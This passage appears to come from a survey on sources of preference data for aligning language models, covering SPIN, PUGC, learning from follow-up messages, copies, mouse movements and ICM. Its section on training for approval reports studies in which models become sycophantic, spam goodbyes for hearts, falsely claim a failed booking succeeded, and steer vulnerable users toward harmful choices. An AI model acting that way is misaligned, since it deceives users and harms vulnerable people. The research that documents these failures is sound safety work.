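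$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Once the model matches the data, both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be labelled as preferred. The ratio is then one for every answer, and DPO no longer moves the policy from its reference.

For the question about whether water is wet, suppose 80% of the example answers are "YES" and the rest are "YES, water is wet.", while the model writes the short answer only 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, one round raises the model's share of short answers to 80%. With $\lambda = 2$, the first three rounds raise it to 50%, 67% and 74%. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy overshoots. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the share would jump to 98% in the first round and return to 20% in the second. Chen and colleagues note that increasing $\lambda$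 makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

Starting from a version of Mistral 7B already trained on UltraChat, SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds. Training the model further to imitate the same conversations improved the score by no more than 1%. After one round, SPIN roughly matched a DPO model trained on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, and after two rounds it did better.

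The paper describes the example answers as human data, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat conversations. The experiment therefore depended on those models writing better answers than Mistral did. This is plausible, but a policy trained with SPIN can at best match the data. If a model already gives better answers than the examples, the same loss makes it worse. In the water example, a model that gives the short answer 95% of the time would fall to 80%. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also uses only demonstrations, but learns a reward model and a policy together, and reports better results than imitation.

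### Scoring answers against existing posts

People post a lot of advice and opinion online without language models in mind. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such posts to rank a model's answers. In its method, PUGC, a language model writes a question that the post could answer, and the question is discarded if the post doesn't contain enough information. The policy then writes several answers. A reward model scores each one using the post as a reference, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

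PUGC therefore uses a reward model to label the pairs, but fits the policy to them directly, usually with DPO. It assumes that a post contains what its writer considers a good answer, and that a reward model can recognise answers that agree with the post. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a version of Mistral 7B already trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Win rate |
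|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, without posts | 26.6% |
| PUGC with 60,000 posts | 35.9% |
| PUGC, with posts used only to write the questions | 31.1% |
| PUGC, with a random post as the reference | 16.7% |
| PUGC, with a different reward model | 16.1% |

PUGC gained 9.4 points over DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. About half of this came from the new questions and the rest from giving the reward model the post. With a less capable starting model, the gain was only 2.0 points. The results also depended heavily on the reward model. The one that worked was trained to compare answers with a reference. The alternative ranked near the top of a standard benchmark but encouraged very long answers.

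The quality of the posts mattered less. With 25,600 posts, the win rate was between 31% and 32% whether the researchers used high-scoring posts, low-scoring ones or a mixture. The sample included code and an existing set of instructions as well as advice and opinion. PUGC did not improve performance in mathematics or coding, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable posts and to the reward model's weakness in those subjects.

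One of their examples shows a limit of the assumption. A post's author recommends cooking steak in a cast-iron pan, so an answer that recommends the pan is labelled preferred and one that recommends grilling is labelled rejected. If the author had liked grilling, the labels would have been reversed. The method treats one person's opinion as the preference of everyone who asks the question.

### Learning the source instead of the quality

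SPIN's labels record where an answer came from. They are useful for learning quality only if quality is a large part of what distinguishes the two sources. Suppose 60% of example answers are correct, compared with 50% of the model's, and 90% of example answers open with a polite phrase, compared with 10% of the model's. If the two properties are independent, the difference in log-ratios that SPIN fits is

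$$\log\frac{0.6/0.5}{0.4/0.5} = 0.41 \;\text{ for being correct,}\qquad \log\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.1/0.9} = 4.39\;\text{ for the phrase.}$$

A wrong answer with the phrase then scores about four points higher than a correct one without it. Given both answers, a perfectly trained model would pick the wrong one as the example 98% of the time.

In theory, SPIN still ends up with 60% correct answers, because it stops when it matches the data. In practice, much of the early training signal would be about the phrase. A reward model trained on the same pairs is riskier, because it rewards the phrase more than ten times as much as correctness, and nothing makes reinforcement learning against it stop at the data's mix of properties.

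A sample from Chen and colleagues' experiment shows both kinds of change. When asked how people commute in Southampton, the original model made up percentages for each form of transport. After one round, it gave no percentages, which is an improvement, but it also opened by saying it lacked the latest data, much as the example answer did. This sample does not show whether the model had become more careful about facts or had learned to write disclaimers.

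*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that differences such as verb choice and format can dominate a reward model trained to separate demonstrations from a model's own output. To prevent this, it takes both responses in each pair from similar models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested the problem more directly by comparing two ways of making pairs that teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. When the preferred answers were refusals written by people, the model refused too often and forgot other abilities. These problems did not occur when the same model had written the preferred refusals under a special instruction. The human refusals contained wording to which the model assigned very low probability, so training had to change much more than the decision to refuse.

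Developers can check for this problem before training. *More is Less* (2025) trained a simple linear classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers in several safety datasets. When the classifier separated them almost perfectly, DPO tended to teach the policy superficial patterns instead of safe behaviour. When it could hardly separate them, the pairs seemed to contain too little information about safety. Datasets between these extremes worked best.

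Using one model to write both answers only partly solves the problem. *Icon²* (2025) points out that if a developer instructs a model to be helpful for one answer and unhelpful for the other, the answers may differ mainly in length and politeness. PUGC avoids this because the same policy writes all the answers under the same instructions, but its reward model could still favour answers that merely sound like the post.

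### When the choice of recordings acts as a label

Someone has to decide which behaviour to record and when to stop, and those decisions can also contain a preference. This is why the policies that Li and colleagues trained with zero, random or negated rewards could still do well. In effect, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm looks for the policy with the highest recorded reward among those that stay within the recordings over the long run. The exact condition for success is that all such policies are nearly as good as the best one:

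$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal{R}}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\;\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ is the set of possible wrong rewards, and $\Pi(\tilde r)$ contains the policies that stay within the recordings and do best on the wrong reward $\tilde r$. $J$ is the true expected return, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss. The full condition also covers policies that nearly meet these requirements. The recordings must include the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take, though they can also include worse behaviour.

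Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. They used 15 datasets of simulated movement from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed recordings, and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

| Recordings | What indicates good behaviour | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping and walking, moderate skill | Recordings end when the robot falls | Good with the two most clearly pessimistic algorithms |
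| Walking and half-cheetah, expert skill | All the behaviour is good | Expert level with all five algorithms |
| Hopping and walking, many different policies | Little, because there are many ways to stay within the data | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Half-cheetah, other skill levels | Nothing, because every recording has 1,000 steps | At best similar to imitation in most cases |
| Robot-arm tasks | Success ends a recording, while failures run until a time limit | Usually as good as imitation or better with the same two algorithms |

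*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), however, trained a scheduling system on random solutions and found that broad coverage in the recordings helped when they were complete and the reward matched the goal. When either condition failed, the advantage shrank or reversed.

Studies that credit preference labels with a policy's success may be mistaken, because a policy trained on recordings that already favour good behaviour may do well whatever reward the labels produce. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that on many benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant gave results similar to or better than those with the true reward. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reported that a learned reward was often unnecessary when the recordings came only from experts, but was needed when they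 were random or multi-task.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. To measure a dataset's bias, they find the gap between the best possible return and the worst return from a policy trained on a wrong reward, then divide the best possible return by that gap. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst policy gets 80, the bias is 5. If the worst policy gets 20, the bias is 1.25. The bias is infinite when even the worst policy matches the best possible return, as happened with the expert recordings of hopping and walking.

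Some later studies of preference learning have adopted such checks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested its datasets with all three wrong rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used robot-arm recordings on which random or constant rewards do not work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a zero-reward score beside the true-reward score for each task. Suppose a policy scores 80 with zero rewards, 85 with rewards learned from preferences and 90 with the true rewards. The recordings and the algorithm account for the first 80 points, and the preference labels add five of a possible ten.

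## Preferences inferred from what users do

The rankings in the previous section came from choices someone made while producing the data. Users add evidence afterwards when they react to an answer by complaining, rephrasing the request, copying a paragraph, pressing a heart or stopping reading. Records of these actions cost almost nothing to collect, but a developer has to work out what each action means.

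### Learning from the user's next message

A language model can often correct its answer once the user complains. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to train the model on its first answer, by measuring how probable that answer becomes when the model also sees the user's next message. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the response and $o$ the next message, the $i$-th token of the response gets the score

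$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The same model supplies both probabilities, so the method, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), needs no reward model, second response or preference label.

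In the water example, suppose the model originally gave the "YES" in "YES, water is wet." a probability of 90% and the comma after it 60%. When the model also sees the complaint "I said YES or NO only", these become 95% and 5%. The scores are 0.05 for "YES" and −2.48 for the comma, so training barely changes the probability of the correct word and strongly discourages the explanation that follows. A preference label on the whole answer does not record where the mistake is.

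An equivalent form of the method moves the policy's whole distribution over the next token towards the one it has with the message in view:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\pi) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means the target stays fixed during each training step. A model that sees the complaint would probably stop after "YES", and training teaches the model that does not see it to do the same. The method therefore assumes the model understands the message and changes its behaviour for the better.

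Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an idealised argument that SDPO maximises a reward the user never states. It assumes that users choose their messages with probability

$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

where $r(x,y,o)$ is the user's reward if the conversation continues with message $o$. It also assumes that the model takes the message into account exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Averaged over the messages a user might send, the score of a whole response is then

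$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right] = r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

This resembles the formula behind DPO, but here $Z$ depends on the response as well as the prompt, so it does not cancel when we compare two responses. Suppose every possible message is worth five points more to the user after answer A than after answer B. Then both $r$ and $\log Z$ are five points higher for A, and the two answers get the same score. The result therefore does not show that training favours the answer with the higher reward.

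The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the water example. Users complain about extra words mostly when an answer has them, so by Bayes' rule the complaint should make the long answer more probable. SDPO avoids this by prompting the model to use the message as guidance, so the model treats the complaint as an instruction rather than as evidence about what it wrote. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

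The main experiment used 14,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The conversations came from WildFeedback, which keeps the roughly 3% of the public WildChat collection that shows signs of feedback. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the hard prompts from Arena-Hard cover mathematics and coding.

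| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9% | 81.9% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1% | 83.2% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9% | 85.0% | 15.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat conversations | 50.7% | 84.5% | 13.4% | 62.4% |

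The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B improved by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers from OpenAI's models cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the gains do not come from copying those models. Unfiltered conversations still helped a little on two benchmarks, perhaps partly because unrelated messages have little effect. When a user followed an email draft with a multiplication question, the scores were close to zero throughout the draft.

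SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. However, another language model both simulated the user and judged the results. This flexibility is a risk because SDPO cannot distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

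*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to a user without training the model. The method takes the difference between the model's internal representations of its answers before and after the user asks for changes, averages this difference over many conversations, and adds the average to the model's representations when it answers a new question. This works only if a user's requests have something in common across topics and usually lead to a more satisfying answer. In tests with 40 simulated users, who may be more consistent than real ones, the best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons with the original.

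### What follow-up messages contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, supplied the correction or asked for something missing.

Praise was rare and not always a sign of a good answer. In both datasets, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In one dataset, many of these prompts were attempts to bypass the model's safety training. Training a model to repeat answers that drew praise would therefore reinforce some answers it should not have given.

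Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Liu and colleagues report that simply training a model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints can make it worse.

They also tried to use the content of complaints. A stronger model was given the complaints and rewrote the criticised answers. Training on the rewritten answers improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. These results are less encouraging than those for SDPO, but the two studies used different benchmarks and training methods.

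One possible cause is that a complaint often adds a wish that the prompt did not contain, so an answer that satisfies it may look worse to someone who asks the same question without that wish. The stronger model rewrote answers using the complaints and also answered the same prompts without them. A reward model given the complaint preferred the answer written with it 48% of the time, but a reward model given only the original prompt preferred that answer 19% of the time.

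Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this by splitting each message into parts and learning from each part differently. Their method, SLIFT, considers the set of all answers that fully satisfy the original request. If every such answer must meet a demand in the message, they call the demand a *Fix*. If only some of them meet it, it is a *Spec*, an optional refinement. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is *Null*. Suppose the user in the water example had written three things:

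| Part of the message | Kind | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| "I said YES or NO only." | Fix | The model learns to do this by default |
| "Put it in bold." | Spec | A second component learns when to suggest it |
| "And why is ice slippery?" | Null | None |

SLIFT learns from Fixes using the SDPO loss and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The second component receives only the request and the model's draft answer, and either keeps the draft or suggests a refinement. If both kinds of demand were used to train the default behaviour, one user's taste for bold text would affect the answers everyone gets.

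Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts of real users' messages as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. SDPO learns from all three. In a test with simulated feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6, and lowered that of Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 49.8 to 48.7. SLIFT raised the two models' scores to 55.9 and 53.2, respectively. When Ministral 3 was trained on real feedback with SLIFT, it gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Using both Fixes and Specs to train the default behaviour gave an IFEval score 2.1 points lower than SLIFT's.

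Li and colleagues also measured how often the first feedback on a task was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. Simulated users met this standard in 97.0% of tasks, and real users in 50.4%. Comparing the same kinds of task barely narrowed the gap. Tests with simulated users, including tests of personalisation, may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

### Copied answers and silent users

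A developer can also train a reward model on simpler actions, such as copying an answer or sharing it. The difficulty is what to do with the answers that nobody copied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

$$\text{copied} = \text{liked}\times\text{acted}$$

Each variable is 0 or 1, so a copy means the user liked the answer and acted on it. Without a copy, the user either liked the answer but did not act on it, disliked it but would have copied a good one, or disliked it and would not have copied anything.

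Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and 60% of answers in casual chat. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat answers they like, so the overall copy rates are 48% and 3%. A reward model trained with every uncopied answer labelled as disliked would score chat answers much lower, even though users like both kinds equally often.

If $p$ is the probability that the user likes an answer and $t$ the probability that the user would act, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

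$$w = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

In the example, this is 23% for a factual answer and 59% for a chat answer. Not copying an answer is therefore much stronger evidence of dislike where people usually copy good answers.

The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$. It sets $w=1$ for copied answers and uses the formula for the rest. The network for $p$, which serves as the reward model, then minimises

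$$-\,w\log \hat p - (1-w)\log(1-\hat p)$$

In effect, an uncopied answer counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. A similar loss trains the network for $t$. The updated estimates give new values of $w$, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues proved that this loss is unbiased if the values of $w$ are correct, but data on copying alone cannot determine those values. A 3% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like a chat answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 60% of those copy it. Because $p$ and $t$ are interchangeable in the formulas, swapping the two networks' estimates everywhere would fit the data equally well. As with a reward and its negative, the developer needs outside information to choose between them, such as a pretrained model's sense of quality or some explicit ratings.

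The tests simulated user actions from three datasets with explicit ratings. The researchers hid some of the positive ratings and treated the rest as copies. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as disliked | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
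| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The correction helped most when few of the liked answers were copied. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the uncorrected reward model was about 0.65 when 10% were copied and 0.10 when 90% were. When Qwen2.5 7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, was 83.8% with the uncorrected reward model and 92.6% with ImplicitRM.

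However, the simulation hid positive ratings at random, so every liked answer in a dataset was equally likely to be copied. It did not reproduce the difference between factual questions and casual chat that motivates the method. The method also assumes that copying always means approval, though people may copy a faulty answer to show someone the error.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether mouse movements and gaze reveal which answer a user prefers. These signals are available even from users who never copy or rate anything. Crowd workers asked language models about topics of their choice while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. After cleaning, the dataset covered 59 workers. For 695 questions, workers saw two answers side by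 side and said which they preferred.

Reward models given only the text predicted these choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. A model that used reading behaviour reached 64%. The most predictive signals were how long users spent on each answer and how far they read. Mouse movement was more informative than gaze, particularly for long answers, because users had to move the mouse to scroll.

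The 64% figure is probably too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the answers they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% with all the measurements.

The predictions then served as labels for training eight small language models with a robust version of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

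| Source of the labels | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Predictions from mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |

Surprisingly, training on predictions of the workers' choices worked better than training on the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that the predictions, unlike the stated preferences, come with confidence levels that their training loss can use. They trained on the stated preferences with ordinary DPO instead of this loss, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the mouse data. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate, but the best result came from the version without it.

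A reward model that relies on mouse data can score an answer only with a recording of somebody reading it, whereas most reward models can score any new text. Each new round of training therefore needs new recordings, and a policy cannot be trained against the reward model in between. Someone must also state preferences at the start so that the model can learn what the mouse movements mean. Companies could collect mouse data without users' consent, and Chang and colleagues warn that their work may encourage this.

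### Training for approval

The methods so far are meant to infer accurately what users like. A separate problem arises when a developer trains a policy to get more of a particular reaction from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, called a Love reaction, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team chose this signal because people who used it were more likely to return to the chatbot in their second week.

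Meta trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not optimised for hearts, the model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in reactions.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They gave hearts a different weight in each version and tested each one in the live product on at least a million prompts.

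| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The models' replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also steered conversations toward an end. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most strongly trained model began using phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes produced a goodbye on every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

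The reward model correctly predicted that real users would give more hearts, but hearts measure only part of what makes an answer good. This differs from the failure in which a policy finds text that a reward model scores too highly. The researchers found that the reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced the bias against refusals.

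In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

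### Approval and benefit

Users can approve of an answer that does them no good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: people like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer straight away though its harm may appear much later, they may not see what the system did, and some may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

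To see what a policy learns from user ratings, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Llama had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the tests at the start, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

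In one test, the model had to make a booking with software that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip essential medicine. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to influence the people whose ratings trained it by playing down the risks.

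Training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to encourage bad habits in the few users who reward it for doing so, even though most people would probably object. Williams and colleagues found this in tests with simulated users who described a harmful urge. Only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, but the model could see notes about each user's character, and it learned to encourage those users while giving sensible advice to the others. In one example, a man described losing his temper with his wife and staff. The model suggested working on his anger when the notes described him as independent, but blamed his staff and wife when the notes described him as gullible.

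Ratings from a sensible majority don't protect vulnerable users if the policy can recognise them as different, because those ratings only teach it to treat the majority well. Suppose harmful advice raises the approval rate of vulnerable users from 20% to 90% and lowers that of everyone else from 80% to 10%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, average approval is 78.8% when everyone gets sensible advice and 11.6% when everyone gets harmful advice. It is highest, at 80.2%, when only the vulnerable users get harmful advice.

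The model could learn to target vulnerable users without explicit notes. In further experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it could learn to tell the two groups apart from small differences in their first messages or from their replies. Feedback from paid labellers is somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

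Williams and colleagues used simulated users and do not claim that these represent most people. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful answers and that some clue identifies them. It is uncertain how quickly a deployed model would learn this behaviour from real ratings, which are sparser and less consistent than simulated ones.

### Remedies and their limits

Reducing the weight on user reactions is the simplest remedy. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 did not say goodbye repeatedly, but it still used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. It also gained only 9.7% more hearts, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness reward model also gives a high score. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so nothing checked whether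 the answers trained for hearts were helpful.

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour. It scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. These tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

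The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by warning someone that reading subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. Such remarks are harder for a filter to catch because they could be honest advice.

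Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to think, some of the text was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models wrote justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A developer is more likely to find such behaviour by inspecting answers to the kinds of users and prompts from training, but outside evaluators rarely have access to those.

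For methods that learn from messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that shows the model the user's reply, so that the model can disregard some requests. They have not tested this, and it would depend on the model applying the principles correctly. SLIFT already ignores parts of a message that conflict with the original request, but a harmful follow-up to a harmful request may not conflict with it.

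Han and colleagues propose using longer-term signals, such as whether users come back or trust the system, but warn that these are harder to predict from a single response. A user may also come back more often to a chatbot that encourages a harmful habit, so return visits don't reliably measure benefit. To measure benefit, a developer would need to know what happened after the conversation, such as whether a booking existed or a patient took their medicine, and chat logs seldom contain that information.

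## Labels a pretrained model generates for itself

When a developer has only prompts and pairs of responses, the remaining source of preferences is what a pretrained model has learned from text. Without labels that show what the developer means by "helpful", it is difficult to elicit the model's judgement of which response is more helpful rather than some other judgement.

Asking a pretrained model for labels directly often fails. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, to judge pairs of chatbot answers. It did no better than chance, so they proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together.

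### Searching for labels that fit together

ICM turns each judgement into a statement that is true or false, for example that response A is more helpful than response B. For a set $D$ of labelled statements, the base model reads all the statements and labels except one, and predicts the missing label. If $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$, the score of the whole set is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\; D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

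The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. It is high when the model can infer each label from the others, which suggests they all follow one concept. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$, which usually starts at 50, sets the weight of mutual predictability.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness. Two compare lying with honesty, one in each direction, and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The table shows four ways to label them, with invented probabilities that the model assigns to each label given the other three.

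| What the labels mark as more harmless | Probability of each label | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 90% | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and cheating | 60% | 0 | −102 |
| Honesty and cheating | 20% | 0 | −322 |
| Everything (all four statements true) | 95% | 4 | −14 |

The third labelling follows no single concept, so its labels are hard to predict. The second is as orderly as the first but reversed, and it scores lower only because the model knows what "harmless" means. The last gets the best score of all, since identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty is small. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

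1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If two statements now contradict each other, try every consistent way of labelling them and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

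The *temperature* $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. The search can also return to a statement and correct its label. On average, it needed two to four steps per statement. It often got trapped when it started with random labels for the entire dataset. When it started with no labels, the model had too little context to infer the task.

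### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 on the labels that ICM produced. The models had to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot answers was better (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy after training on labels from different sources.

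| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Alpaca is the only dataset that tests preferences, and on it ICM's labels beat human ones by 2.5 points. However, each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. Part of the lead may come from avoiding individual annotators' mistakes.

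The researchers chose the gender task because models do it much better than people, who got 60% right. It stands in for future tasks on which human labels would limit a model's performance.

Wen and colleagues tested whether these models might tolerate wrong labels so well that any roughly accurate set would do. They made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked less well on all the benchmarks they tried. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are more useful because they match the model's own understanding of the task.

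### An assistant trained on these labels

Wen and colleagues then removed the human labels from a full RLHF pipeline. They used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pairs were too long to fit together in one prompt, so they changed how the search measures mutual predictability. They split the pairs into groups, trained a copy of the model on all groups but one, and used that copy to relabel the group it had not seen.

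The pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced preference labels and was then trained on them to become a reward model. A second reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. The researchers used each reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning, for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. This is still reward-model RLHF, with only the source of the preferences changed. The two assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

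The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus, so people might have ranked the assistants differently. The two Sonnet reward models also differed in quality. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, the model trained on ICM's labels averaged 79%, below the one trained on human labels. The difference was clearest on two hard sets of questions, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% and most others were near chance.

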